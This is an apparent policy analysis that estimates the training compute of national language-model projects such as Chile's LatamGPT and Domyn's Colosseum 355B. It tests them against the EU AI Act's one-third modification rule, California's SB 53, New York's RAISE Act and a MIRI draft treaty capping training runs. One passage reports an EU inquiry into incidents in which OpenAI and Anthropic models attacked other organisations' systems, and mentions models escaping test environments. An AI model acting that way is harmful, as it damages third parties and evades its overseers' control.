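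Florez probably divided the total computation by the chips' 8-bit peak speed. That gives 5.8 days for this run and 38.4 days for a 2-trillion-token run from scratch, which he put at 39 days. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, a good speed for a large model, LatamGPT's run would take about 29 days, or 88,000 chip-hours. The $360,000 cost Florez gave also fits the longer time better, because it works out at about $4 per chip-hour over 29 days but almost $20 over six days. The slides also mention 256 chips, which would shorten the run to about two weeks.

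One of the slides lists the total as "126M FLOPs", while others list 126 million PFLOPs, which is $10^{15}$ times more. The slip is harmless in a talk, but it is a reason to ask developers for their parameter and token counts as well as a total.

### Run B: Colosseum 355B

Colosseum is the best-documented example of continued pretraining at close to a large developer's scale. It was built by Domyn (called iGenius until 2025), which sells AI to banks, public administrations and other regulated customers. Domyn took a finished model, trained it further, enlarged it to 355 billion parameters by adding layers, and quadrupled the length of text it could handle. The three published accounts disagree on the token counts.

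| Account | Tokens in the base | Tokens added | Added as a share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGenius' *colosseum_355b_instruct_16k*, the model card | 9 trillion | 2 trillion | 22% |
| NVIDIA's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries* | 8 trillion | about 2.5 trillion | 31% |
| Domyn (2026), in *Domyn-Large* | 11 trillion | 2 trillion | 18% |

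The model card is probably right about Colosseum's size. None of the accounts names the base model, but it was almost certainly Nemotron-4 340B. Both models pass 18,432 numbers per token between layers and have a vocabulary of about 256,000 pieces. Nemotron has 96 layers of about 3.45 billion parameters each, and Colosseum has 100 layers. Adding four such layers to Nemotron's 341 billion parameters gives 354.8 billion.

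If Nemotron was the base, the other figures are easy to explain. NVIDIA trained Nemotron on 8 trillion tokens in what it called formal pretraining, then on 1 trillion more in a "continued pretraining phase". NVIDIA's account of Colosseum seems to leave out that last trillion. Domyn's figure of 11 trillion is the model card's total after the Italian run, so the company's later article seems to have counted the 2 trillion tokens from that run twice.

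The 2.5 trillion figure is harder to rule out. NVIDIA gives it as the size of the dataset, but the team may not have used all of it. NVIDIA also gives a total of 10 trillion, which is 8 trillion plus 2 trillion rather than 2.5 trillion.

The computing time also suggests 2 trillion tokens rather than 2.5 trillion, though it is weaker evidence. The enlarged model trained on 2,880 H100 chips, which ran at 33 percent of their peak speed and later at 37 percent. At those speeds, 2 trillion tokens would take 47 to 52 days and 2.5 trillion would take 59 to 66. NVIDIA reports that Domyn finished "within two months", and that time included experiments with the settings. But Domyn did some of the training before enlarging the model, when the chips ran at 40 percent, so 2.5 trillion tokens could also have fit in that time.

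Run B, the Italian run, therefore took about $4.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, or $5.3\times10^{24}$ if the team used the whole dataset. Nemotron's original training took $1.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so Run B added 23 percent to that, or 29 percent using the higher figure.

### Run C: a sparse base model

Run C is hypothetical. Many of the strongest open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, which send each token through only a small part of their parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. If a government trained such a model on 1 trillion tokens, the run would take

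$$6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (1\times10^{12}) = 2.2\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is more than three times as much text as LatamGPT used, with 1.8 times as much computation. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run would add about 7 percent to that training.

Florez compared LatamGPT's figures with what appear to be this model's, and estimated that pretraining this model would take 14 months on 256 H200 chips. That implies the chips would run at about 35 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is realistic. His figure of six days for LatamGPT therefore looks even more like a mistake.

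### The runs against the thresholds

Laws and draft agreements set their limits at powers of ten between $10^{22}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP. The table below lists the runs in order of size, with a few pretraining runs for comparison.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of base's training | Highest line passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EstLLM, Estonia (Llama base) | 8 billion | 47.9 billion | $2.3\times10^{21}$ | 0.3% | none |
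| Poro 2 8B, Finland | 8 billion | 165 billion | $7.9\times10^{21}$ | 1% | none |
| Poro 2 70B, Finland | 70 billion | 165 billion | $6.9\times10^{22}$ | 1% | $10^{22}$ |
| SEA-LION 70B, Singapore | 70 billion | 200 billion | $8.4\times10^{22}$ | 1% | $10^{22}$ |
| **Run A: LatamGPT** | 70 billion | 300 billion | $1.26\times10^{23}$ | 2% | $10^{23}$ |
| **Run C: hypothetical** | 37 billion | 1 trillion | $2.2\times10^{23}$ | 7% | $10^{23}$ |
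| **Run B: Colosseum 355B** | 355 billion | 2 to 2.5 trillion | $4.3$ to $5.3\times10^{24}$ | 23 to 29% | $10^{24}$ |
| *Pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B* | 70 billion | over 15 trillion | $6.3\times10^{24}$ | | $10^{24}$ |
| *Pretraining of Nemotron-4 340B* | 341 billion | 9 trillion | $1.8\times10^{25}$ | | $10^{25}$ |
| *Training of Grok 4* | not published | not published | about $5\times10^{26}$ | | $10^{26}$ |

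As of September 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest published estimate of training computation. By that estimate, its training used about 4,000 times as much computation as LatamGPT's run and about 100 times as much as Colosseum's. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the gap between national projects and the leading developers may be wider than the table suggests.

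A threshold of $10^{23}$ would fall in the middle of the real projects. LatamGPT is only 26 percent above it, and would have been at the threshold if it had used 238 billion tokens. The Singaporean run, on a model of the same size, is 16 percent below. A regulator using this threshold would have to settle small differences in how teams count computation, and would mostly be separating projects by how much text they had collected. A threshold of $10^{24}$ would be well above all the language runs and well below Colosseum.

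### Why chip-hours give a separate count

The estimate of $6ND$ depends on what a developer says about its model and data. Someone who can see the hardware can make another estimate without that information:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation},$$

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the training achieves. The two counts use different evidence, so they can check each other. If a team reports 300 billion tokens but trains on 3 trillion, the $6ND$ figure will look normal, while the chips will run about ten times too long.

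Smaller discrepancies are hard to interpret because utilisation varies a lot. Meta published the chip-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models, so we can estimate each model's utilisation by assuming it was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | H100 chip-hours | FLOP by $6ND$ | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | $7.2\times10^{23}$ | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | $6.3\times10^{24}$ | 25% |
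| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | $3.6\times10^{25}$ | 33% |

Meta doesn't say what the chip-hours include. Some may have gone to fine-tuning, training on long documents or interrupted work. If so, the chips were faster than these percentages suggest. An inspector who saw only the hours for the 70B model and assumed 40 percent utilization would get $1.0\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which is 60 percent more than the formula gives and right at one of the thresholds.

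A developer can also change its utilisation substantially. Domyn's team raised its utilisation from 25 to 40 percent before enlarging the model, mainly by spreading the model over fewer chips and overlapping communication with calculation. The same chips could then do 60 percent more training in the same time. Interruptions reduce the amount of training that chips can do. Loading a saved copy of Colosseum onto about 3,000 chips took 15 to 20 minutes, so every restart used 750 to 1,000 chip-hours before training resumed.

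GPU-hour totals depend on what is counted as a GPU. Dorkin and colleagues report 10,592 GPU-hours for continued pretraining of their Llama-based Estonian model. Their supercomputer's AMD chips each contain two processors, and they counted each processor as a GPU. An inspector who took these for H100 hours at 40 percent utilisation would calculate $1.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which is above the $10^{22}$ line and more than six times the estimate from model size and token count. The team's other model, based on Apertus, needed 15,744 GPU-hours, 49 percent more, for nearly the same number of tokens, although the formula based on size and tokens gives the two runs almost equal totals.

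### What the count leaves out

The number format complicates estimates based on hardware. Domyn switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers during its run. The formula counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the total doesn't change, but the chip's peak speed doubles. Domyn's training steps became only 1.15 times faster. NVIDIA's figure of 37 percent utilisation for the 8-bit phase must therefore be a share of the 16-bit peak, since it would be about half that against the 8-bit peak. If an inspector assumed that Colosseum's chips ran for two months at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, the estimate would be $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly three times the $4.3\times10^{24}$ calculated from model size and training tokens.

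Chips may also do more arithmetic than the formula counts. To save memory, the Estonian team used gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recalculates them when they are needed. If all of them are recalculated, the count rises from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. A rule would have to specify whether it limits the operations that training requires or the operations that the chips perform, which can be a third more.

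Trial runs are a larger omission. Dorkin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 GPU-hours for all their experiments, including about 26,000 for continued pretraining of the two main models. If the experiments were about as efficient as the final runs, the whole project used nearly $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP. That is above the $10^{22}$ line, although each main run used only about a quarter of that line's amount. The Finnish team's trial with three passes over the Finnish text also used more tokens than its final run, about 190 billion going by Zosa and colleagues' description.

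A project can also use a lot of computation to make its training data. The Finnish team had Llama 3.3 70B write up to 64 answers to each prompt and then kept a good one. Generating text takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, because the model isn't learning from what it writes. If each answer averaged 500 tokens, generating them for the roughly 1.35 million prompts that ended up with such answers could have taken up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP. Continued pretraining of the team's 8B model took $7.9\times10^{21}$ FLOP. Both Finnish models used the generated answers, so it isn't clear which model's total should include this computation, or whether it counts as training at all.

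A FLOP limit also restricts some languages more than others, because a run's computation depends on the number of tokens it processes. If a tokenizer splits Amharic into several times as many tokens as the same text in English, one training pass over the Amharic version takes several times as much computation. Under a fixed limit, an Ethiopian project with such a tokenizer could train on far less text than a Spanish-speaking one.

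The amount of computation also depends on whether we count one run or all the training behind a model. After Colosseum, Domyn cut the model down to about 260 billion parameters and continued pretraining it on some 50 billion tokens to make Domyn-Large. This continued pretraining took about $8\times10^{22}$ FLOP, less than LatamGPT's run. Fine-tuning may have taken more, since it covered 2.5 million examples of up to 32,000 tokens each. Together, the training of Nemotron, Colosseum and Domyn-Large took at least $2.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

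Finally, FLOP are a poor guide to how capable the finished model will be. A government that trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 on LatamGPT's 300 billion tokens would use $6.7\times10^{22}$ FLOP, about half of what LatamGPT used on Llama, and would fall below the $10^{23}$ line that LatamGPT exceeded. The run might not cost half as much, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. Newer dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, can also take less computation to adapt. The 27-billion-parameter Alibaba model that beat Llama on most of the general tests in *Local Knowledge at a Price* would take $4.9\times10^{22}$ FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens, or 39 percent of LatamGPT's total, if it is dense. A limit on the computation of the adaptation run alone would therefore be easier to meet with some stronger and newer base models than with the one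 Chile chose.

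## Does existing law treat the adapted model as a new one?

In the European Union, someone who adapts another developer's model usually becomes responsible for a new model only if the adaptation took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most language projects add no more than about two percent, but Domyn's Colosseum comes close to the threshold on one account of its training. California counts later training together with the original run, but its statute probably puts no duties on a developer who adds a little training to someone else's very large model. These laws determine who must document a model, assess its risks or report accidents, and none of them prohibits a training run. They are precedents for where to set a threshold, but a treaty would attach very different consequences to crossing it.

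### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A public authority or an organisation outside Europe can be a provider. The Act mentions that people may modify or fine-tune such a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission tried to specify this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

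Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.) That is hard to judge directly, so the Commission offers an indicative sign:

$$C_{\text{added}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}},$$

where $C$ is training computation. If the model stays the same size, the number of parameters cancels out and the rule becomes a comparison of token counts. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, so the line for anyone adapting it is about 5 trillion.

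If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold that depends on the type of base model. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the $10^{25}$ FLOP above which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. For other models, it is about $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a third of the $10^{23}$ FLOP above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose.

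Each fallback is roughly the lowest threshold that the ratio would give for a model in that class, so a developer that keeps its token count secret can make the rule much stricter for everyone who builds on its model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio gives a threshold of $2.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP, 63 times the fallback.

The Commission made this choice because it expects a modification of this size to change the model enough that regulators and companies building on it need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used enough data to raise copyright questions. When the base model has systemic risk, the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change that risk.

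The Commission's reason for using a ratio is that training on a given amount of text takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the base model. The Commission also says that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

The one-third rule is a guide rather than a strict cutoff. The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says that each case will need its own assessment. Its *General FAQ* is more categorical, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original computation. A government team that read only the FAQ would think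 it was safe below that line, but the guidelines leave the Commission room to argue that a smaller run changed the model significantly.

The rule also depends on who does the training. If the original provider continues training its own model, or has someone else do it on its behalf, the Commission regards the result as the same model. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the one-third threshold applies only to downstream actors. MiniMax's continued pretraining of its own model on 7.5 trillion tokens would therefore not create a new model under the guidelines. If another company trained Llama 3.1 on that many additional tokens, it would use half the computation of the original training and become a provider.

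### What the Commission counts

The guidelines settle some of the counting problems in the Estonian, Finnish and Italian projects. The Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so Domyn's switch between them doesn't affect its total. The Estonian team repeated some calculations to save memory, and developers can leave such repeats out of the count. They can also leave out experiments that only taught the researchers something. Most of the Estonian team's 100,000 GPU-hours would probably not count.

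Computation used to generate training text can count towards one threshold but not another. For models below the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. To decide whether a model passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, it uses a broader cumulative count, which includes generating private training data, even samples that the team discarded. The computation used to generate the Finnish team's rejected answers would therefore count towards the $10^{25}$ threshold, unless the team had made those answers public, but not towards the $10^{23}$ threshold.

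The cumulative count also includes the computation used to train any weights that a model inherits. The Commission compares the added computation with the base model's to decide whether a modifier becomes a provider, but counts all the computation to decide whether the model might have systemic risk.

### The rule applied to the three runs

| Run | Added FLOP | Share of base | One-third line | Fallback line | Base and run together |
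|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: LatamGPT | $1.26\times10^{23}$ | 2% | $2.1\times10^{24}$ | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | $6.4\times10^{24}$ |
| B: Colosseum 355B | $4.3$ to $5.3\times10^{24}$ | 23 to 29% | $6.1\times10^{24}$ | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | $2.3$ to $2.4\times10^{25}$ |
| C: hypothetical, on DeepSeek-V3 | $2.2\times10^{23}$ | 7% | $1.1\times10^{24}$ | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | $3.5\times10^{24}$ |

LatamGPT is far below the one-third line, and the Chilean team would have had to train on about 17 times as much text to reach it. But if Meta had kept its token count secret and the team could not estimate it, the fallback would have applied, and the run was almost four times that limit. A run on a 70-billion-parameter dense model reaches the fallback at about 79 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of the text Meta used, so the Finnish and Singaporean runs on models of that size would be over it too.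 The hypothetical run on DeepSeek-V3 would use well under a third of the base model's training compute but more than six times the fallback.

If a team like LatamGPT's did become a provider, its duties would be fairly light because they would cover only the modification. The team would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it released the model as open source, it wouldn't have to write the documentation or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It would still need the copyright policy and the summary. This open-source exemption requires a genuinely free licence, and the Commission rules out licences that demand extra permission above a certain number of users. A national project may therefore lose the exemption because of its base model's licence terms.

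Colosseum is a much closer case. The token counts in its model card put the run at 23 percent of the original computation, but NVIDIA's account describes less original training and more added training, which puts the figure as high as 32.5 percent. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so the true figure for a run estimated at 32.5 percent could be anywhere from about 23 to 42 percent, on either side of the threshold.

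The classification would matter more to Domyn than to the Chilean team. If the base was Nemotron-4 340B, its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the Act would presume that it poses systemic risk. A modifier who passed the one-third threshold would take on the duties for models with systemic risk, which include notifying the Commission within two weeks, testing the model and reporting serious incidents. If nobody could estimate the base's computation but the Commission had classified it as having systemic risk, Colosseum would exceed the fallback threshold on any of the published accounts.

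Counting total compute for systemic risk but only added compute for provider status leaves a gap for base models just below $10^{25}$ FLOP. Suppose a company takes a base that required $9\times10^{24}$ and adds $2\times10^{24}$. The total is $1.1\times10^{25}$, above the systemic-risk line, but the addition is only 22 percent of the original, so the company doesn't become a provider under the ratio. The same could happen with any base between $7.5\times10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$. The compute figures alone wouldn't make anyone new responsible, though the Commission could still argue that the model's systemic risk had changed significantly, or designate the model itself.

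The guidelines also don't address whether successive modifications count together. Three developers could each add 30 percent to the computation used to train the model they received, and the final total would be more than double the original model's. None of them would pass the one-third threshold if the Commission compared each run only with the model that developer started from.

### California and New York

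California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative.

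None of the three runs brings its model to the threshold under this count. Even Colosseum and its base together reach only about a quarter of it. But if a developer published a model trained with $9.99\times10^{25}$ operations and a national project added a run the size of LatamGPT's, the total would be just over $10^{26}$. The adapted model would then be a frontier model although the original wasn't, and the national project would have contributed about 0.1 percent of the computation.

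The project probably would not have a frontier developer's duties. AGORA's text defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the threshold. The national project has itself used only a small share of the computation. *More on SB 53*, in the newsletter Out of Control, interpreted a slightly different draft the same way before the bill passed, and concluded that a large company could avoid the duties by licensing and customising someone else's base model.

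A reader disagreed in the comments, asking why the original training run wouldn't also count for the person doing the fine-tuning if the total includes it. The statute's wording allows the question, but I think the narrower reading, that it doesn't count, is stronger. If a modifier inherited the base developer's computation, the condition about what the person has used would add almost nothing, because anyone who trained a frontier model would already meet it. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

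On that reading, a small training run on a very large base model doesn't make anyone new responsible for the adapted model. The original developer probably doesn't become responsible for it either. *Out of Control* raised the concern that SB 53 might require that developer to report on versions that strangers had modified. But a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, and the original developer doesn't release the adapted version. The model in the example above would be a frontier model with no frontier developer.

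According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act also covered any model made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Continued pretraining on human-written text wouldn't have counted as distillation, because it starts with the old model's parameters and trains them on other data.

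The legislature has since removed the distillation test. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions, including the condition about what the person has used. It also limits "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a foreign ministry that trained a national model itself would apparently be outside the law, while a company that trained the model for the ministry could be covered. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

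An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have used a third kind of test, a fixed threshold for added computation. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations would have created a new covered model. Colosseum's run used at most about a sixth of that. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* notes.

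### Relative or cumulative counting?

The relative count measures what the modifier did, which for LatamGPT is 2 percent, so it is more useful for deciding whether the Chilean team did anything substantial. The cumulative count measures all the compute that went into the finished model, which is $6.4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, 98 percent of it contributed by Meta. This count is better for guessing how capable the model might be, but it would be almost the same if the Chilean team had done nothing.

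Neither the relative count nor the cumulative total reflects how much a short training run can change a model. NVIDIA's 300-billion-token run and the Estonian team's chat vector both improved their models considerably, but both changes would be minor by the relative count and would barely raise the cumulative total. The Commission concedes that training computation is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, which is presumably why its test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the ratio is only a sign that it has.

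A fixed ratio also allows more added training as base models grow. A third of Llama 3.1 70B's training is $2.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP, while a third of Llama 3.1 405B's is about $1.2\times10^{25}$. If xAI published the weights of Grok 4, another developer could add $1.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP and remain below the one-third threshold. That added training alone would exceed California's frontier threshold.

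The Commission's argument about model size answers only part of this objection. The compute used to train base models also grows when developers train them on more text, and the ratio then allows a modifier to use more text as well. The guidelines' examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and another with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens. A modifier could train the first on another 1.1 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, and the second on another 12 trillion. The rule therefore treats models of different sizes equally, as the Commission intended, but allows much more additional training on models that were originally trained on more text.

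A fixed threshold for added computation, like the one in SB 1047, would avoid this growth. But training a larger model on the same text would use more computation and so come closer to the threshold, which is the problem the Commission wanted to avoid. A fixed threshold would also miss short fine-tuning.

### Duties and enforcement

All these laws let a developer continue a training run after crossing the threshold. In Europe, a developer that expects its model to pass $10^{25}$ FLOP may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, but it doesn't need permission to continue. New York comes closest to a restriction. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The New York State Senate's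 text doesn't limit how much the developer may train. In California, the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could also recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall would take a model off the European market, but it wouldn't undo the training or prohibit another training run.

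So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One set concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The second set matters more to national projects because a modifier who becomes a provider must publish such a summary even for an open-source model.

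In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but describes a request for information. It also quotes an official who said that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations might open in December 2026 or January 2027. None of the reported actions concerns whether someone became a provider by modifying another developer's model, so the one-third rule still seems untested.

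## Would a treaty that caps training permit it?

Under the most detailed treaty text published so far, Chile's LatamGPT would be illegal, Singapore's SEA-LION would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and Estonia's model could go ahead without telling anyone. The text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They offer the text as an example for future negotiators and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats the limits, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a conference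 version under the original title in July.

### How the draft classifies continued pretraining

Scher and colleagues define a training run in Article II as any process that optimises a model's parameters through gradient-based or other learning methods. Their examples include pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a government couldn't escape the limits by calling its run fine-tuning.

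The agreement distinguishes pre-training from post-training. Pre-training is the run that first optimises the parameters on large datasets, before any adaptation to a task or subject. Post-training is any later run, including "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". Under that clause, building a national model by further training today's Llama or Qwen would count as post-training. Training Llama on raw Spanish text, for example, would be post-training even if the team used the pretraining objective and hundreds of billions of tokens.

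Article IV sets the limits, in total operations per run:

| Kind of run | No oversight | Report and approval | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a new model | up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | above $10^{24}$ |
| Post-training | up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ | above $10^{23}$ |

The classification is less certain for models created after the agreement. Suppose Chile trained a new 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes $8.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP, and a year later wanted to add 300 billion tokens of new text. The addition would count as post-training and exceed the post-training limit. If the team had planned all the training as one pretraining run, the total would be $9.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP, which inspectors could approve. The notes on Article IV suggest that Scher and colleagues had older models in mind when they set the lower limit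 for post-training, but the article's wording covers every post-training run.

The draft also has no test for when a heavily altered model stops being "an AI created before" the agreement. Domyn added layers to its base model to make Colosseum, then cut the result down to make Domyn-Large. Both would presumably still count as old models. But a team could keep a tenth of an old model's layers and start the rest from random numbers, and the definitions don't make clear whether training the result would be pre-training or post-training.

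The counting rule is stricter than the European Commission's. Scher and colleagues count the operations "done", either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a 32-bit one presumably counts double. Recalculating intermediate results to save memory seems to count too, although the Commission lets developers leave it out. Counting it could put Singapore's SEA-LION over the limit. The run took about $8.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP by the usual formula, but if the team recalculated everything, the chips did about $1.1\times10^{23}$.

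### The limits applied to the national models

| Run | FLOP | Compared with its limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EstLLM, Estonia (Llama base) | $2.3\times10^{21}$ | 2% | no report |
| Poro 2 8B, Finland | $7.9\times10^{21}$ | 8% | no report |
| Poro 2 70B, Finland | $6.9\times10^{22}$ | 69% | needs approval |
| SEA-LION 70B, Singapore | $8.4\times10^{22}$ | 84% | needs approval |
| **Run A: LatamGPT** | $1.26\times10^{23}$ | 126% | banned |
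| **Run C: hypothetical, on DeepSeek-V3** | $2.2\times10^{23}$ | 220% | banned |
| **Run B: Colosseum 355B** | $4.3$ to $5.3\times10^{24}$ | 43 to 53 times | banned |
| *New 70B model, 2 trillion tokens* | $8.4\times10^{23}$ | 84% of the higher limit | needs approval |

LatamGPT could train on only about 238 billion tokens under the limit, so the team would have to drop a fifth of its text. Even the first phase of Omar Florez's plan, 240 billion tokens of general text, would exceed the limit, by less than one percent. The team would probably keep the local text, which is the point of the project, and remove English, code and mathematics, which help to preserve general ability. The limit could therefore harm the model more than a one-fifth cut suggests.

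With margins this small, the accuracy of a team's compute count also matters. LatamGPT's excess is smaller than the error the European Commission accepts in estimates, and Article IV has no comparable tolerance.

Changing the base model would be easier than cutting the text. With either DeepSeek-V3 or the newer 27-billion-parameter Alibaba model, a project could train on the full 300 billion tokens and stay within the limit, so inspectors could approve it. The limit would allow about 450 billion tokens with DeepSeek-V3, more than any language project with a published token count has used. If a strong open base model of moderate size exists for its language, a government that only wants a good model in that language would therefore lose little.

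Colosseum exceeds the limit for new models as well, by a factor of four or five, so reclassifying the run wouldn't help Domyn.

The limit is a poor guide to whether a run makes a model more capable in general. NVIDIA's 300-billion-token run clearly improved the general ability of its 15-billion-parameter model but used only about $2.7\times10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the limit. LatamGPT's run is over the limit, although its results on general tests were poor. Inspectors could refuse to approve NVIDIA's run, but they could not approve LatamGPT's without an exemption or a change in the limit.

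### Why adapting an old model has the lower limit

The oddest result in the table is that Chile could get approval for a new model that takes almost seven times as much computation as the banned adaptation. Florez used that new model as a comparison in his slides.

Scher and colleagues intend the lower limit to stop people from greatly strengthening models that are already above the cap. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those weights or realistically stop people from running them. A treaty can still prevent large modifications, because those require a lot of computation on hardware that inspectors can monitor.

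By this reasoning, the relevant figure is the total computation used to train the finished model. Training LatamGPT, including its Llama base, took about $6.4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, more than seven times as much as the hypothetical new model would take. If capability roughly follows total computation, LatamGPT is the more worrying of the two.

But the rule applies to every old model, including those that were never near the cap. NVIDIA's 15-billion-parameter model had trained on 8 trillion tokens, or $7.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Adding 2 trillion tokens would take $1.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP, which the draft bans. Yet NVIDIA could seek approval to train a new model of the same size on all 10 trillion tokens, for $9\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Both models would have the same total training computation, but starting over would take five times as much new computation. A limit on total training computation for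 smaller base models would avoid this, but the draft doesn't have one.

A state that followed the rule literally would also end up with more pretraining experience than it needed. At the price implied by Florez's slides, Chile's new model would cost about $2.4 million instead of $360,000. It would be trained on less than a seventh of the text that Meta used for Llama 3.1, so it would probably be weaker than the model Chile could have downloaded. Most governments would presumably shrink the adaptation instead. Still, it's strange for a treaty against advancing AI to make pretraining the legal route for a team that wants to use more computation.

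### What a state would have to submit

Singapore's run, for example, would need approval. Before training began, the government would report it to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agency that would administer the agreement. The report would include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The CTB could ask for further documents, and could refuse the run if its staff didn't get enough access to the data.

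That could be awkward for national projects, whose data are often their most sensitive asset. Dicta used text from private companies, and Ukraine is collecting text for a model with possible military uses. The draft includes some protections. CTB staff would read the data under supervision, either at the training site or through a secure system, with a log of who saw what. Inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices away.

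Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. Either country could refuse or demand changes, and Article IV doesn't list permitted grounds or set a deadline. This would be hard to accept for a government that wants its own model because it fears an American "kill switch", since either country could stop it from training the model, although neither could switch off the finished one. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan would follow the agreement without formally joining it, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it did so on the same terms, training a large Taiwanese language model would require written permission from Beijing.

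The inspectors would also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. An ordinary language run should pass, since MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that monitored runs could use methods that existed before the agreement. A project that invents a new method might not pass. Scher and colleagues count tokenizer methods, data selection and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and language projects often experiment in these areas.

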